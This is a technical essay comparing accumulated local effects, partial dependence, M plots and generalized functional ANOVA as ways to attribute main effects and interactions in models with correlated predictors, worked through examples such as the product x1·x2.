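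A second simulation includes an interaction: the response is x1 + x2 + x1·x2 plus noise, and x2 is close to −x1. The local effect of x1 is 1 + x2. With the slope of −0.98 that Liu and colleagues estimated for x2 against x1, the ALE curve is x1 − 0.49x1² and the total effect is 0.02x1 − 0.98x1², apart from constants. The linear term remains in the ALE curve but almost vanishes from the total effect, because x2 falls as x1 rises. Both curves open downward because the correlation is negative. The curves from the trained network matched the formulas.

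Splitting the total effect into its parts can also show which effects are stable. In a neural network fitted to home lending data with 24 predictors, Liu and colleagues found three predictors with similar total effects. For two of them, the predictor's own effect dominated and was stable across refits. The third had its effect mainly through other predictors, and several of these cross effects varied between fits.

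Liu and colleagues are more wary of plotting the average local effect without accumulating it. In their example, x4 appears only in the term 0.8·x2·x4, so its local effect is 0.8·x2. When the predictors are independent, this effect averages zero at every value of x4. When x2 and x4 have a correlation of 0.98, the average rises in a straight line with x4, and Liu and colleagues warn that such plots no longer show clean main effects. They recommend accumulated plots instead, but the ALE curve for x4 is the integral of that same line, a parabola that still includes the influence of x2.

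### The average partial derivative

Averaging the slope of the ALE curve over the data gives the average local effect among all cases:

E[ALE′(X1)] = E[ E[∂f/∂x1 | X1] ] = E[∂f/∂x1]

The right-hand side is the average partial derivative, which is the change in the mean output, per unit of x1, if x1 rises slightly in every case and nothing else changes. Such quantities are common in regression analysis, where they are called marginal effects. *A formal framework for generalized reporting methods in parametric settings* (2022) proves a relation between generalised marginal effects and ALE.

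For the product, the average partial derivative is E[X2] = 0. The parabola's slope, ρx1, also averages zero, because the curve falls on the left as steeply as it rises on the right and each side has the same number of cases. An analyst who averages the derivative over all cases can therefore correctly report that x1 has an average effect of zero, while one who averages it separately at each value of x1 can correctly report a curved main effect.

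PD does not always preserve the average partial derivative. For the function x1²·x2, the local effect of x1 is 2x1x2, which averages 2ρ, or 1.8 at ρ = 0.9. The ALE curve has slope 2ρx1², with the same average, but the PD curve is zero everywhere because X2 has mean zero. PD would therefore mislead an analyst who wants to know how the mean output responds to a small increase in x1 across the actual cases, while ALE would give the right answer. In the running example, both methods give the correct average, which is zero.

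Squaring the local effects before averaging stops positive and negative values from cancelling. Liu and colleagues describe this average square as an established measure of a predictor's importance. For the product it is E[X2²] = 1, whatever the correlation, so x1 matters equally in this sense at every ρ. It has two parts:

1 = ρ² + (1 − ρ²)

The first part is the variance of the ALE curve's slope over the data, and the second is the variance of the local effects around that slope. The ALE curve accounts for 81% of the variation in the local effects at ρ = 0.9 and 9% at ρ = 0.3.

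The slope of the ALE parabola at each value of x1 is the average local effect among cases with that value. A conditional average has the smallest mean squared error of any prediction from the same information, so among all curves that depend on x1 alone, the ALE curve has the slope closest to the local effects of the actual cases. Its mean squared error is 1 − ρ², compared with 1 for the flat PD curve. The ALE curve therefore has the smaller error whenever the correlation isn't zero, but at ρ = 0.3 the error falls only from 1 to 0.91.

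### Wrong and right readings

Apley and Zhu warn against reading an ALE plot as showing how the response would change if one predictor moved across its whole range while the other stayed fixed. When the predictors are highly correlated, such a move requires extrapolation, so they consider this reading wrong even for an additive function. They give the same warning about PD plots.

In the running example the function is known everywhere, so extrapolation is not a problem, but the ALE curve still doesn't show how a single case's output changes with x1. For a case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.9, moving x1 from −2 to 2 with x2 fixed raises the output in a straight line from −1.8 to 1.8. At ρ = 0.9 the ALE curve over the same range is a parabola, which no case's output in the data follows as x1 changes. The curve falls from 1.35 to −0.45 and then rises to 1.35 again.

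Grömping explains that the ALE curve bends because it adds up slopes from different cases. In her example, the local effect of x2 is −0.5 + 0.1x1, so the prediction for each case changes linearly with x2. When x1 and x2 have a correlation of −0.9, cases with x2 = 40 have an average x1 of 13.6 and an average slope of 0.86, while cases with x2 = 60 have an average x1 of 6.4 and an average slope of 0.14. The ALE curve therefore flattens as x2 increases.

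Apley and Zhu illustrate the correct reading of an ALE curve with an additive function in which a predictor's effect is its square. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and plot the average change in the output across each. Each change applies only to the cases in its bin and needs no extrapolation. The ALE curve adds up these changes to make the overall effect easier to see. Read this way, the parabola at ρ = 0.9 means that a small increase in x1 raises the output by an average of 0.9 per unit among cases near x1 = 1, and lowers it by the same amount among different cases, near x1 = −1, which have different values of x2.

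The height of the ALE curve is not a prediction either, as Bodensteiner warns. For the product, outputs for cases with a given x1 differ from the overall average by twice that height.

### Does the joined curve mean anything more?

Between x1 = 0 and x1 = 2, the ALE curve at ρ = 0.9 rises by 1.8, which is halfway between the average changes for cases at the two ends. Cases at x1 = 0 have an average x2 of 0, so moving them to x1 = 2 would change their output by an average of 0. Cases at x1 = 2 have an average x2 of 1.8, so moving them back to x1 = 0 would lower their output by an average of 3.6.

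It does have a meaning as a share of a larger change. A typical case with x1 = 0 has x2 = 0 and an output of 0, and a typical case with x1 = 2 has x2 = 1.8 and an output of 3.6. To get from the first point to the second, both predictors must change. How much of the 3.6 comes from changing x1 depends on the route:

| Route from (0, 0) to (2, 1.8) | Change while x1 moves | Change while x2 moves | Total |
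|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first, then x2 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Both together, in a straight line | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

When x1 and x2 change together along the straight route, the chain rule separates their contributions. The ALE curve corresponds to this route because the average x2 among cases with a given x1 lies on the line x2 = 0.9x1. The two contributions add up to 3.6, which is the rise in the M plot, and the contribution of x2 is the cross effect that Liu and colleagues calculate.

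If the function were additive, x1's share would be the same on every route. The rise in the ALE curve from x1 = 0 to x1 = 2 would then equal the change in output for any case that moved between those values, whatever its x2. This is why Apley and Zhu treat ALE's recovery of additive functions as the strongest justification for joining the local effects. For x1·x2, the share depends on the route, and the relation between the predictors determines which route ALE uses.

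## Is it a flaw that accumulated local effects absorb part of an interaction?

For the product x1·x2, ALE gives x1 a parabola only because x1 is correlated with x2. Grömping calls ALE plots "defective" for this reason. She grants that they are quick to compute and avoid extrapolation, and that PD can go badly wrong when a flexible model has to extrapolate. She objects to ALE's estimand, the quantity it would compute if the function and the distribution of the predictors were fully known.

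### Grömping's linear model

Grömping makes her case with the linear model f = 200 + x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.1x1x2 (means 10 and 50, variances 4 and 25). For x2, the three methods give these curves, leaving out constants:

| Correlation | PD | ALE | M plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.5x2 | 2.3x2 − 0.018x2² | 1.94x2 − 0.036x2² |
| 0 | 0.5x2 | 0.5x2 | 0.5x2 |
| 0.9 | 0.5x2 | −1.3x2 + 0.018x2² | −0.94x2 + 0.036x2² |

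The ALE curves are closer to the PD line than their formulas make them look. The coefficient −1.3 is the slope at x2 = 0, which is ten standard deviations below the mean. At x2 = 50, the ALE slope equals the PD slope of 0.5 for the negative correlation too (2.3 − 0.036 × 50 = 0.5), because cases there have an average x1 of 10, the same as in the full data.

Rearranging Grömping's general formula shows where the methods part. Write β2 and β3 for the coefficients of x2 and x1x2, μ1 and μ2 for the means, σ22 for the variance of x2 and σ12 for the covariance. Then

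ALE slope at x2 = (β2 + β3μ1) + β3(σ12/σ22)(x2 − μ2)

The first bracket is the PD slope. Grömping objects to the second part, which is zero at the mean of x2 and has opposite signs above and below it. Both curves rise by 10 between x2 = 40 and x2 = 60. When the correlation is 0.9, the ALE curve slopes downward only below x2 = 36, a region that contains about three cases in a thousand.

Her model is closely related to the running example. If z1 = (x1 − 10)/2 and z2 = (x2 − 50)/5 are the predictors in standard units, the function becomes

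f = 235 + 12z1 + 2.5z2 + z1z2

Grömping's model is the product of two standard normal predictors, plus a linear term in each and a constant. PD gives z2 the main effect 2.5z2, and ALE gives it 2.5z2 + ½ρ(z2² − 1), so the dispute is about the same parabola as before. Here the linear term is steep enough to make the parabola a modest correction, whereas the running example has no linear term, so the parabola is the whole ALE main effect.

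There are good reasons to prefer the straight PD line here. The bend in the ALE curve does not describe any single case, and the PD line agrees with ordinary regression practice. A linear regression fitted to data from this model without the interaction term also gives x2 a slope of 0.5, whatever the correlation. In Grömping's 2,000 simulated cases with correlation 0.9, this regression explained 97.2% of the variance, compared with 98.2% for the regression with the interaction. PD gives x2 the same line in both regressions, but ALE gives a curve when the interaction is included.

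### The comparison with M plots

Nobody in this debate defends the M plot as a picture of a predictor's effect. Grömping's central argument is that ALE shares its fault of mixing in correlated predictors. As she reports their position, Apley and Zhu hold that one should not expect an interaction with a correlated predictor to stay out of the main effect. She replies that one could then excuse the M plot "with the same right" for taking in a correlated predictor's main effect. (Apley and Zhu are more tentative than this in their passage on x1·x2.)

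The parallel is mathematically exact, because the slope of the ALE curve for x1 is E[∂f/∂x1 | X1 = x1], which is the M plot of ∂f/∂x1. Grömping writes that ALE has the same problems for "the estimation of local changes" that M plots have for the function itself. For the product x1x2, the local effect of x1 is x2, a function that does not contain x1. Its M plot is still the sloping line ρx1, which ALE accumulates into a parabola. If it is a mistake to read a sloping M plot of x2 as an effect of x1 when x2 is the function itself, there needs to be a reason to accept that reading when x2 is the derivative.

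For additive functions, ALE recovers the main effects and M plots do not, so M plots are wrong in cases where the right answer is undisputed. ALE never attributes to x1 a term that lacks x1, because the derivative of that term with respect to x1 is zero. Anything the ALE curve for x1 absorbs therefore comes from terms that contain x1, and in an interaction those terms belong to x1 as much as to the other predictor.

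M plots can also mislead analysts more than ALE plots do. In Grömping's model, the local effect of x2 is positive whenever x1 is above 5, which is true of more than 99% of cases. But at x2 = 50, the M plot has a slope of −1.66 when the correlation is −0.9 and 2.66 when it is 0.9. An analyst who relied on it would get the direction of the effect wrong at the negative correlation and its size wrong at the positive one. The ALE slope there is 0.5 for both correlations.

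So this defence of ALE doesn't extend to the M plot, which fails the additive recovery test. But passing the test doesn't show that ALE treats interactions correctly, because the test only concerns functions without interactions. PD passes too, so the test can't settle the choice between PD and ALE. Any blend of the two also passes. For instance, a curve halfway between them would return the right answer for every additive function, and would give x1 the main effect ¼ρ(x1² − 1) in the running example.

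### Partial dependence absorbs part of the product too

In Grömping's formula the coefficient of x2 is −0.5, but the PD slope is +0.5. The difference comes from the interaction term, as one can see by writing it around the means of the predictors:

0.1x1x2 = 0.1(x1 − 10)(x2 − 50) + 5x1 + x2 − 50

PD counts the x2 on the right-hand side as part of the main effect, which changes the slope from −0.5 to 0.5. Grömping rightly calls this reasonable, because −0.5 is the slope for cases with x1 = 0, which is five standard deviations below the mean, so it describes almost no cases. A main effect can therefore include part of the product term without being flawed. Her objection has to be the narrower one that a main effect may depend on the mean of the other predictor but not on its correlation with the predictor in question.

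Molnar responds to her result in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. He accepts that the ALE curves in her model bend because they absorb part of the interaction. He thinks this isn't necessarily wrong, since it is less clear where an interaction belongs when predictors are correlated. ALE defines a main effect differently from the linear formula. He concedes that the mismatch between the ALE curve and the regression coefficient is unintuitive.

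The concession may be larger than necessary. PD does not match the coefficient of x2 in her formula either, and the coefficient one should hope to match depends on where x1 has its zero. If the analyst measures x1 from its mean, the coefficient of x2 becomes 0.5 and PD matches it. ALE then matches it at the mean of x2 and on average over the cases, but differs elsewhere because its curve still bends. The bend is the unintuitive part of ALE, since no choice of zero removes it.

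Grömping also concludes that if ALE moves part of the interaction into the main effects, ALE interaction plots must lack that part. Zhu and Apley, however, describe the second-order ALE term as capturing the "pure interaction effect". Both descriptions are correct by their own standard. In the running example, the ALE interaction is x1·x2 − ½ρ(x1² + x2²) plus a constant that depends on the centring. Applying PD to this surface gives a main effect of −½ρ(x1² − 1) for x1, so the interaction is not pure by PD's standard. Applying ALE to the PD interaction, x1·x2, gives a main effect of +½ρ(x1² − 1), so that interaction is not pure by ALE's standard.

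A complete decomposition can't settle either complaint, because ALE and PD both have one. ALE terms add up to the function, and *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) proposes a decomposition rule under which the PD plot is the main effect plus the intercept. Saying that ALE "absorbs part of the interaction" assumes that x1·x2 is all interaction, with no part that belongs to x1 alone. This is how PD divides the function, and that choice needs its own justification.

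Interactions can change ALE values, although *Package {ale}*, the documentation of an R package for ALE, states that their presence or absence has no effect. In Grömping's model without the term 0.1x1x2, the ALE curve for x2 is a line with slope −0.5. Adding the term changes the slope to 0.5 if the predictors are uncorrelated, and bends the curve if they are correlated.

### Two functions that nearly coincide

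There is a better argument for the parabola than the ones so far. It is a derivation from the definitions, not a result that Apley and Zhu or Grömping report. Take again the product and the additive function that resembles it near the diagonal:

f = x1·x2 and g = ½(x1² + x2²)

Since x1 − x2 is normal with mean 0 and variance 2(1 − ρ), the difference g − f = ½(x1 − x2)² has mean 1 − ρ and standard deviation √2·(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9 the latter is about 0.14, roughly a tenth of the standard deviation of the product. As ρ approaches 1, the mean and standard deviation of the difference both shrink to zero, so the two functions give nearly the same output in nearly every case.

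Because g is additive, its main effect of x1 is unambiguous, and PD and ALE both give ½(x1² − 1). For f, ALE gives ½ρ(x1² − 1) and PD gives 0. The table shows the values of these curves at x1 = 2.

| ρ | Standard deviation of g − f | ALE for f | ALE for g | PD for f | PD for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 1.35 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 1.49 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

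As the functions converge, their ALE main effects converge too, but their PD main effects stay as far apart as before. At ρ = 0.99, f and g give nearly the same outputs for real cases, yet an analyst using PD would report that x1 has no main effect in one model and a strong, U-shaped one in the other.

The PD curve's zero comes from averaging over combinations of x1 and x2 that do not occur. The curve's height for f at x1 = 2 is the average of 2·x2 over all values of x2, and the negative half cancels the positive half. But among cases with x1 = 2 at this correlation, x2 is normally distributed with mean 1.98 and standard deviation 0.14, so outputs are typically near +4 and essentially never negative.

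No method that recovers additive functions can also guarantee that models that nearly agree on the data have nearly the same main effects, so that principle can't be used to defend ALE. Consider the functions x1 and x2. Their difference also has a standard deviation of 0.14 at ρ = 0.99 and vanishes as ρ approaches 1. But any method that recovers additive functions must give x1 a main effect of x1 in the first function and zero in the second.

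The M plot does satisfy the principle. For these two functions, it gives x1 the curves x1 and ρx1, which converge as ρ approaches 1. More generally, it averages outputs over cases that occur, which cannot increase the mean squared difference between two functions. A defender of ALE who cites near-agreement against PD therefore cannot cite it against the M plot, and one who cites additive recovery against the M plot cannot insist on near-agreement in general. Grömping's parallel does have some force, though not quite where she applied it.

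We can still make the weaker requirement that if a function is nearly additive on the data, its main effects together should account for nearly all of its variation there. For the product, the PD main effects account for none of this variation, so the PD interaction has the product's full standard deviation of √(1 + ρ²), or 1.35 at ρ = 0.9. The ALE interaction has a standard deviation of 1 − ρ², which is 0.19 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.02 at ρ = 0.99. At these correlations, the two ALE curves therefore correctly show that the product behaves almost like a sum of two parabolas within the data.

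The same is true of any smooth function, not just the product. As ρ approaches 1, the cases move closer to the line x2 = x1, and the two ALE curves add up to the output along that line, apart from a constant. M plots don't add up this way because they count the same variation twice.

But this supports the ALE curves as a pair much more than it supports the curve for x1 alone, because x1's share of the joint effect depends on how the function behaves away from the line, where the data contain little information.

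### Questions about the function itself

Someone who defends PD's zero can reply that f and g are different functions, however similar they look on one data set. Suppose the function is a simulator whose two inputs an engineer can set separately. The engineer could then choose settings in the empty corners of the scatter plot, where f and g have opposite signs, so a summary that treats f and g as nearly the same would mislead. The engineer's question about x1 should not change because an earlier sample of settings happened to be correlated.

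An ALE curve can change even when the model does not. Grömping distinguishes the data used to train a model from the data used to draw its effect curves, which need not be the same. Suppose the function stays x1·x2, but the analyst redraws the curves using a second population, in which the correlation is −0.9 instead of 0.9. The ALE curve flips from 0.45(x1² − 1) to −0.45(x1² − 1), while the PD curve stays at zero.

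She also shows that shuffling the values of the predictor of interest among the cases before computing ALE removes its correlation with the other predictors. The resulting curve approximates PD with less computation. The same method of averaging paired differences can therefore give ALE or approximate PD, depending on whether the analyst keeps the dependence between predictors or removes it. Apley and Zhu cite a suggestion from Roosen's 1995 thesis that it may be better to treat dependent predictors as independent, so as not to mix a predictor's direct and indirect effects. They add that this brings back the extrapolation problem.

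However, PD also changes with the population, because it depends on the mean of the other predictor. In Grömping's model, the PD slope for x2 is 0.5 when x1 averages 10, zero when x1 averages 5, and −0.2 when x1 averages 3. An engineer who wants an answer that holds in every population needs the local effect, −0.5 + 0.1x1, which depends on x1 and so cannot be shown as a single curve for x2.

The reply also assumes that the function is correct in the empty corners. That holds for a known formula and may hold for a good simulator. But highly correlated data give a learning algorithm little basis for choosing between f and g, and PD would give a zero or a parabola depending on which it chose. Grömping limits her claim that PD is sounder to functions that are correct everywhere, which her random forests were not. If the function is correct everywhere, an analyst who wants a summary that ignores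 correlation has good reason to call ALE's parabola a flaw. But if an analyst wants to know how a fitted model behaves on the cases it was fitted to, the summary should reflect the correlation, and PD's zero is more misleading than ALE's parabola when ρ is close to 1.

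## Can a rule for splitting up a function identify the right main effect?

Whether ALE wrongly attributes part of the interaction to x1 depends on how one splits the function, and a function with an interaction can be split in infinitely many ways. Several statisticians have tried to single out one split by setting conditions that its terms must meet. If the conditions are reasonable and only one split meets them, there is good reason to consider its main effects the right ones.

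### AND, OR and a shared interaction

Lengerich and colleagues illustrate the need for a rule with predictors that are either 0 or 1. The product x1·x2 is then the logical AND, which is 1 only if both predictors are 1. The logical OR is 1 if at least one of them is. AND and OR look like two different kinds of interaction, but their sum is always x1 + x2, so

x1 AND x2 = x1 + x2 − (x1 OR x2)

One analyst can describe this function as an AND interaction without main effects, and another as two main effects that each raise the output by 1, minus an OR interaction. Both descriptions give the same predictions.

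Lengerich and colleagues propose to count as interaction only the variation that main effects cannot explain. Suppose the four combinations of values are equally likely, and let XOR be +1 when the predictors differ and −1 when they are equal. Then

AND = 0.25 + 0.5(x1 − 0.5) + 0.5(x2 − 0.5) − 0.25·XOR

OR = 0.75 + 0.5(x1 − 0.5) + 0.5(x2 − 0.5) + 0.25·XOR

Under this rule AND and OR have the same main effects, and their interactions have the same pattern with opposite signs.

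A weaker rule, that every term must average zero, does not uniquely determine the main effects. In the running example, one can write the interaction as (x1 − a)(x2 − b), which gives x1 a main effect with slope b. The interaction averages ρ + ab, so it averages zero whenever ab = −ρ. As Lengerich and colleagues point out, this still leaves one number free. At ρ = 0.9, for example, the condition holds for a = 0.9 and b = −1, but also for a = −0.3 and b = 3, so the main effect of x1 can be a line that falls with slope −1 or one that rises with slope 3.

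### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues turn their rule into an algorithm, which they call purification. It applies to models made of decision trees, because the output of such a model is constant within each cell of a grid and an interaction between two predictors is therefore a table of numbers. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each cell of the table a weight, such as the share of cases that fall into it.
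2. For each row, which has a fixed value of x1, compute the weighted average. Subtract it from every cell in the row and add it to the main effect of x1 at that value.
3. Do the same for each column, adding the averages to the main effect of x2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every row and column averages zero. One round is usually not enough, because correcting the columns unbalances the rows.
5. Subtract the average of each main effect and add it to the constant.

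If the model has interactions among three or more predictors, the algorithm starts with those that involve the most predictors and then moves to smaller ones. The model's predictions never change, because each step adds to one term what it subtracts from another.

Now suppose the predictors in the AND example are dependent, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) each making up 40% of cases and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each making up 10%, which gives a correlation of 0.6. In the row where x1 = 1, the output averages 0.8, because x2 is also 1 in 80% of those cases. The first pass over the rows therefore gives x1 a main effect that rises by 0.8, which is its M plot. The first pass over the columns gives x2 a rise of only 0.32. Further passes lower the rise for x1 and increase the rise for x2 until both are 0.5. The final interaction is 0.1 where the predictors are equal and −0.4 where they differ, so it averages zero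 in every row and column (for example, 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0).

Lengerich and colleagues prove that a single round is enough for some simple weightings, including equal weights. For other weightings, they state that each pass at least halves the remaining imbalance. This bound does not hold for strongly dependent predictors. In this table, each pass over the rows or columns leaves 60% of the imbalance, and a higher correlation would leave more.

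The result does not depend on the order of the rows and columns. Purification is also linear, so an analyst who averages many models can purify them before or after averaging. But the result does depend on the weights, so Lengerich and colleagues insist that effects are meaningful only relative to a distribution of the data, which the analyst usually has to estimate.

### Generalized functional ANOVA

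Purification computes the generalized functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. In the classical version, which assumes independent predictors, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. *ANOVA-boosting for Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that such a decomposition is in general impossible when predictors are dependent. For example, x1 + x2 splits naturally into the terms x1 and x2, which are correlated if the predictors are correlated.

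The generalized version asks for less. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its own predictors, a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace the idea to work by Stone in 1994, which Hooker recast in 2007 as an optimisation problem for dependent predictors. With two predictors, the condition says that the main effects f1 and f2 average zero and that the interaction f12 satisfies

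E[f12(X1, X2) | X1 = x1] = 0 for every x1

E[f12(X1, X2) | X2 = x2] = 0 for every x2

These are the zero rows and columns of purification, written for continuous predictors. Nothing requires f1 and f2 to be uncorrelated with each other.

With two predictors, the condition makes the interaction uncorrelated with every function of x1 and every function of x2. The constant and the two main effects together are therefore the best additive approximation to f, meaning the one with the smallest mean squared error over the data. This may not hold exactly with three or more predictors, because the interaction between x1 and x2 may be correlated with x3.

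### The main effect of the product

For x1·x2 we can find the decomposition by trying main effects of the form c(x1² − 1) and c(x2² − 1), with the mean output ρ as the constant. The interaction must average zero among cases with X1 = x1. The average output among those cases, ρx1², must therefore equal the average of the remaining terms:

ρx1² = ρ + c(x1² − 1) + c(E[X2² | X1 = x1] − 1)

Given X1 = x1, X2 has mean ρx1 and variance 1 − ρ², so X2² has mean ρ²x1² + 1 − ρ². The last term is therefore cρ²(x1² − 1), and we get

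ρ(x1² − 1) = c(1 + ρ²)(x1² − 1)

Hence c = ρ/(1 + ρ²), and the main effect of x1 is

f1(x1) = ρ/(1 + ρ²) · (x1² − 1)

The condition for x2 holds by symmetry. An example in *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (Rahman, 2014) confirms the formula. The paper decomposes a function of three correlated normal predictors that contains all three pairwise products. For the pairs with correlations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the interaction terms contain the squares of both predictors with coefficients −5/26, −10/29 and −20/41, each equal to −ρ/(1 + ρ²).

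The generalized functional ANOVA therefore gives a third parabola, between those of ALE and the M plot. Its coefficient is 0.275 at ρ = 0.3, compared with 0.15 for ALE and 0.3 for the M plot. At ρ = 0.9, it is 0.497, compared with 0.45 for ALE and 0.9 for the M plot. The result is close to the M plot when the correlation is weak and close to ALE when the correlation is strong.

This is because the generalized functional ANOVA takes the M plot and subtracts cρ²(x1² − 1), the part that the main effect of x2 already supplies. The correction is tiny at ρ = 0.3 but removes nearly half of the M plot at ρ = 0.9.

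The generalized functional ANOVA suits an analyst who wants the best summary of the output as a sum of curves, while ALE suits one who wants average local effects. At ρ = 0.3, the two ANOVA curves together leave 70% of the output's variance unexplained, compared with 76% for the two ALE curves. But at x1 = 1, the ANOVA curve for x1 has slope 0.55, although a small increase in x1 raises the output of the cases there by an average of only 0.3 per unit, which is the slope of the ALE curve.

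ALE has its own counterpart of orthogonality, in that applying ALE to one of its terms gives back that term and nothing else. Apley and Zhu consider this property more relevant than zero correlation to visualising a predictor's effect. They also object that the generalized functional ANOVA is cumbersome, because it requires estimating the joint distribution of all the predictors and solving for all the terms at once, whereas ALE computes each curve separately.

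### The strength of an interaction depends on the data

The variance of x1·x2 is 1 + ρ². The two main effects together have variance 4c²(1 + ρ²) = 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²). Because the interaction is uncorrelated with both, its variance is what remains:

1 + ρ² − 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²) = (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²)

Dividing by the variance of the output gives the interaction's share:

((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))²

| Correlation ρ | Interaction's share of the variance |
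|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.7 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% |

Every row of this table uses the same function, so the distribution of the predictors affects how strong the interaction is, but not whether it exists. At ρ = 0.9, an analyst can correctly report that interaction accounts for about 1% of the variance and that two parabolas describe almost all the rest. If the same model is applied to a population with uncorrelated predictors, its output is all interaction, with no parabolas.

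The choice of strength measure also matters. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, a common measure, compares the PD interaction with the whole PD surface for a pair of predictors. The PD main effects of the product are zero, so the H-statistic is 1 at every ρ, which is its value for a pure interaction. Two analysts with the same model and data can therefore report interaction strengths of 1% and 100%, and both be correct under their own definitions.

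Correlated main effects make it hard to assign each predictor a share of the variance, even when the predictors don't interact. At ρ = 0.9, the variance of each main effect of the product is 27% of the output's variance, and the variance of the interaction is 1%. The remaining 44% comes from the covariance of the two main effects. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) defines sensitivity indices that add each term's covariances with the other terms to its variance. These indices always sum to 1. For the product, they are about 49% for each main effect and 1% for the interaction.

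Dependence is not the only feature of the distribution that matters. Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke (2017), in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*, use the Ishigami function, a standard test case in sensitivity analysis:

sin(x1)·(1 + b·x3⁴) + a·sin²(x2)

The predictors are independent throughout. When each is uniform between −π and π, the sine of x1 averages zero and x3 has no main effect. When each is uniform between 0 and π, the sine of x1 averages 2/π and x3 has the main effect (2b/π)(x3⁴ − π⁴/5). The interactions are also weaker over the narrower range. Borgonovo and colleagues measure their strength with the mean effective dimension, which is 1 for a function without interactions, 1.24 for this function over the wider range and 1.05 over the narrower one.

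Their motive is that researchers often don't know the right distribution. They report that climate scientists assigned nineteen different distributions to a single input, climate sensitivity, within about ten years. Each distribution gives a separate functional ANOVA, possibly with different main effects.

### Six requirements for a decomposition

A different approach is to leave aside correlations and ask how any sensible method of decomposition should behave. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, state six requirements:

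1. **Unbiasedness.** The constant is the mean output, and every other term averages zero.
2. **Relevance.** If a function has no joint effect of a group of predictors, the term for that group is zero. For a single predictor, this means that a function that does not contain x1 gives x1 no main effect.
3. **Lean decomposability.** A function of only some predictors equals the sum of the terms for those predictors and their subgroups.
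4. **Idempotence.** Decomposing a term again gives back the same term.
5. **Operational orthogonality.** Decomposing a term gives zero for every other term.
6. **Consistency with PD.** When the predictors are independent, the result matches PD.

The first five imply that the method recovers additive functions. Iwasawa and Matsumori regard the sixth as more debatable, but include it to rule out decompositions they consider senseless.

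PD in its usual form fails requirements 4 and 5. Their counterexample is the function x1·x2·x3, where x1 and x2 are correlated, x3 is independent of both, all means are zero and the average of x1·x2 is 1. The PD main effect of x3 is x3. The PD surface for x1 and x3 is zero, because the average of x2 is zero. The usual procedure then subtracts the main effects from this surface, which leaves −x3 as the "interaction" between x1 and x3, even though it does not contain x1.

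The corrected PD decomposition subtracts the main effects of the PD surface itself instead of those of the original function. In the counterexample, the surface is zero, so its main effects are zero and no false interaction appears. Iwasawa and Matsumori prove that this corrected decomposition meets all six requirements. With only two predictors, the two versions are the same, so both give main effects of zero for x1·x2.

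They prove that ALE meets the six requirements too, and construct a further decomposition from conditional expectations. For each case with X1 = x1, it compares the output with what the output would be if x1 had a fixed reference value r, and then averages:

E[f(x1, X2) − f(r, X2) | X1 = x1]

As in ALE, the subtraction cancels anything x2 contributes on its own, so this method recovers additive functions. For the product, the average is (x1 − r)·ρx1. With r = 0, centring gives ρ(x1² − 1), the same curve as the M plot. With r = 1, the main effect is ρ(x1² − x1 − 1), which is not symmetric around zero.

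Unlike ALE, this method would require a fitted model to extrapolate. At ρ = 0.9, cases with x1 = 2 have an average x2 of 1.8. Setting their x1 to 0 leaves that average unchanged, about four standard deviations above the average x2 of cases that normally have x1 = 0.

Three methods therefore meet the same six requirements and give x1 the main effects 0, ½ρ(x1² − 1) and ρ(x1² − 1). The proofs assume predictors with a bounded range, which normal predictors don't have. Cutting off both predictors at −5 and 5, for example, satisfies this assumption. The PD main effect remains exactly zero, by symmetry, and the parabolas change noticeably only near the ends.

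The requirements leave the dispute open because none of them specifies how much of a real interaction between dependent predictors belongs to x1. Relevance and lean decomposability concern functions that lack some effect, consistency with PD concerns independent predictors, and idempotence and operational orthogonality only require a method to be consistent with itself. Dropping the sixth requirement would allow even more answers. For example, Iwasawa and Matsumori describe a decomposition that holds the other predictors at reference values. If the reference value of x2 is 1, the main effect of x1 in the product is the straight line x1.

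### Does generalized functional ANOVA recover additive functions?

Iwasawa and Matsumori exclude the generalized functional ANOVA from their list of acceptable methods because, they write, it does not guarantee the recovery of additive functions. That would be a serious defect, but the method does guarantee recovery whenever the decomposition is unique.

The function x1 + x2, where the predictors are correlated and have mean zero, can be split into main effects x1 and x2 and an interaction of zero. This split satisfies hierarchical orthogonality however strongly x1 and x2 are correlated, because the main effects average zero and an interaction of zero is uncorrelated with everything. If only one decomposition satisfies hierarchical orthogonality, it must be this one. The same argument works for any additive function after centring.

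Iwasawa and Matsumori's example concerns a different method from Hooker's. They define functional ANOVA with plain conditional expectations, so the main effect of x1 is its centred M plot. When x2 equals x1 plus independent noise, the main effect of x1 in the function x1 + x2 is then 2x1, which is wrong. They extend the criticism to Hooker's version by citing Apley and Zhu. But Apley and Zhu object to functional ANOVA decompositions with uncorrelated main effects, which cannot return x1 and x2 when these are correlated. In the same passage, they describe Hooker's terms as only hierarchically orthogonal, which allows the main effects to be correlated.

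*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) distinguishes between a decomposition built from plain conditional expectations and the hierarchically orthogonal decomposition, which it presents as the alternative. For β1x1 + β2x2 with standard normal predictors with correlation ρ, plain conditional expectations give x1 the main effect (β1 + β2ρ)x1. They also produce an interaction of −β2ρx1 − β1ρx2, although the function has none. With both coefficients equal to 1 and ρ = 0.9, the main effects are 1.9x1 and 1.9x2, and the false interaction subtracts 0.9x1 and 0.9x2.

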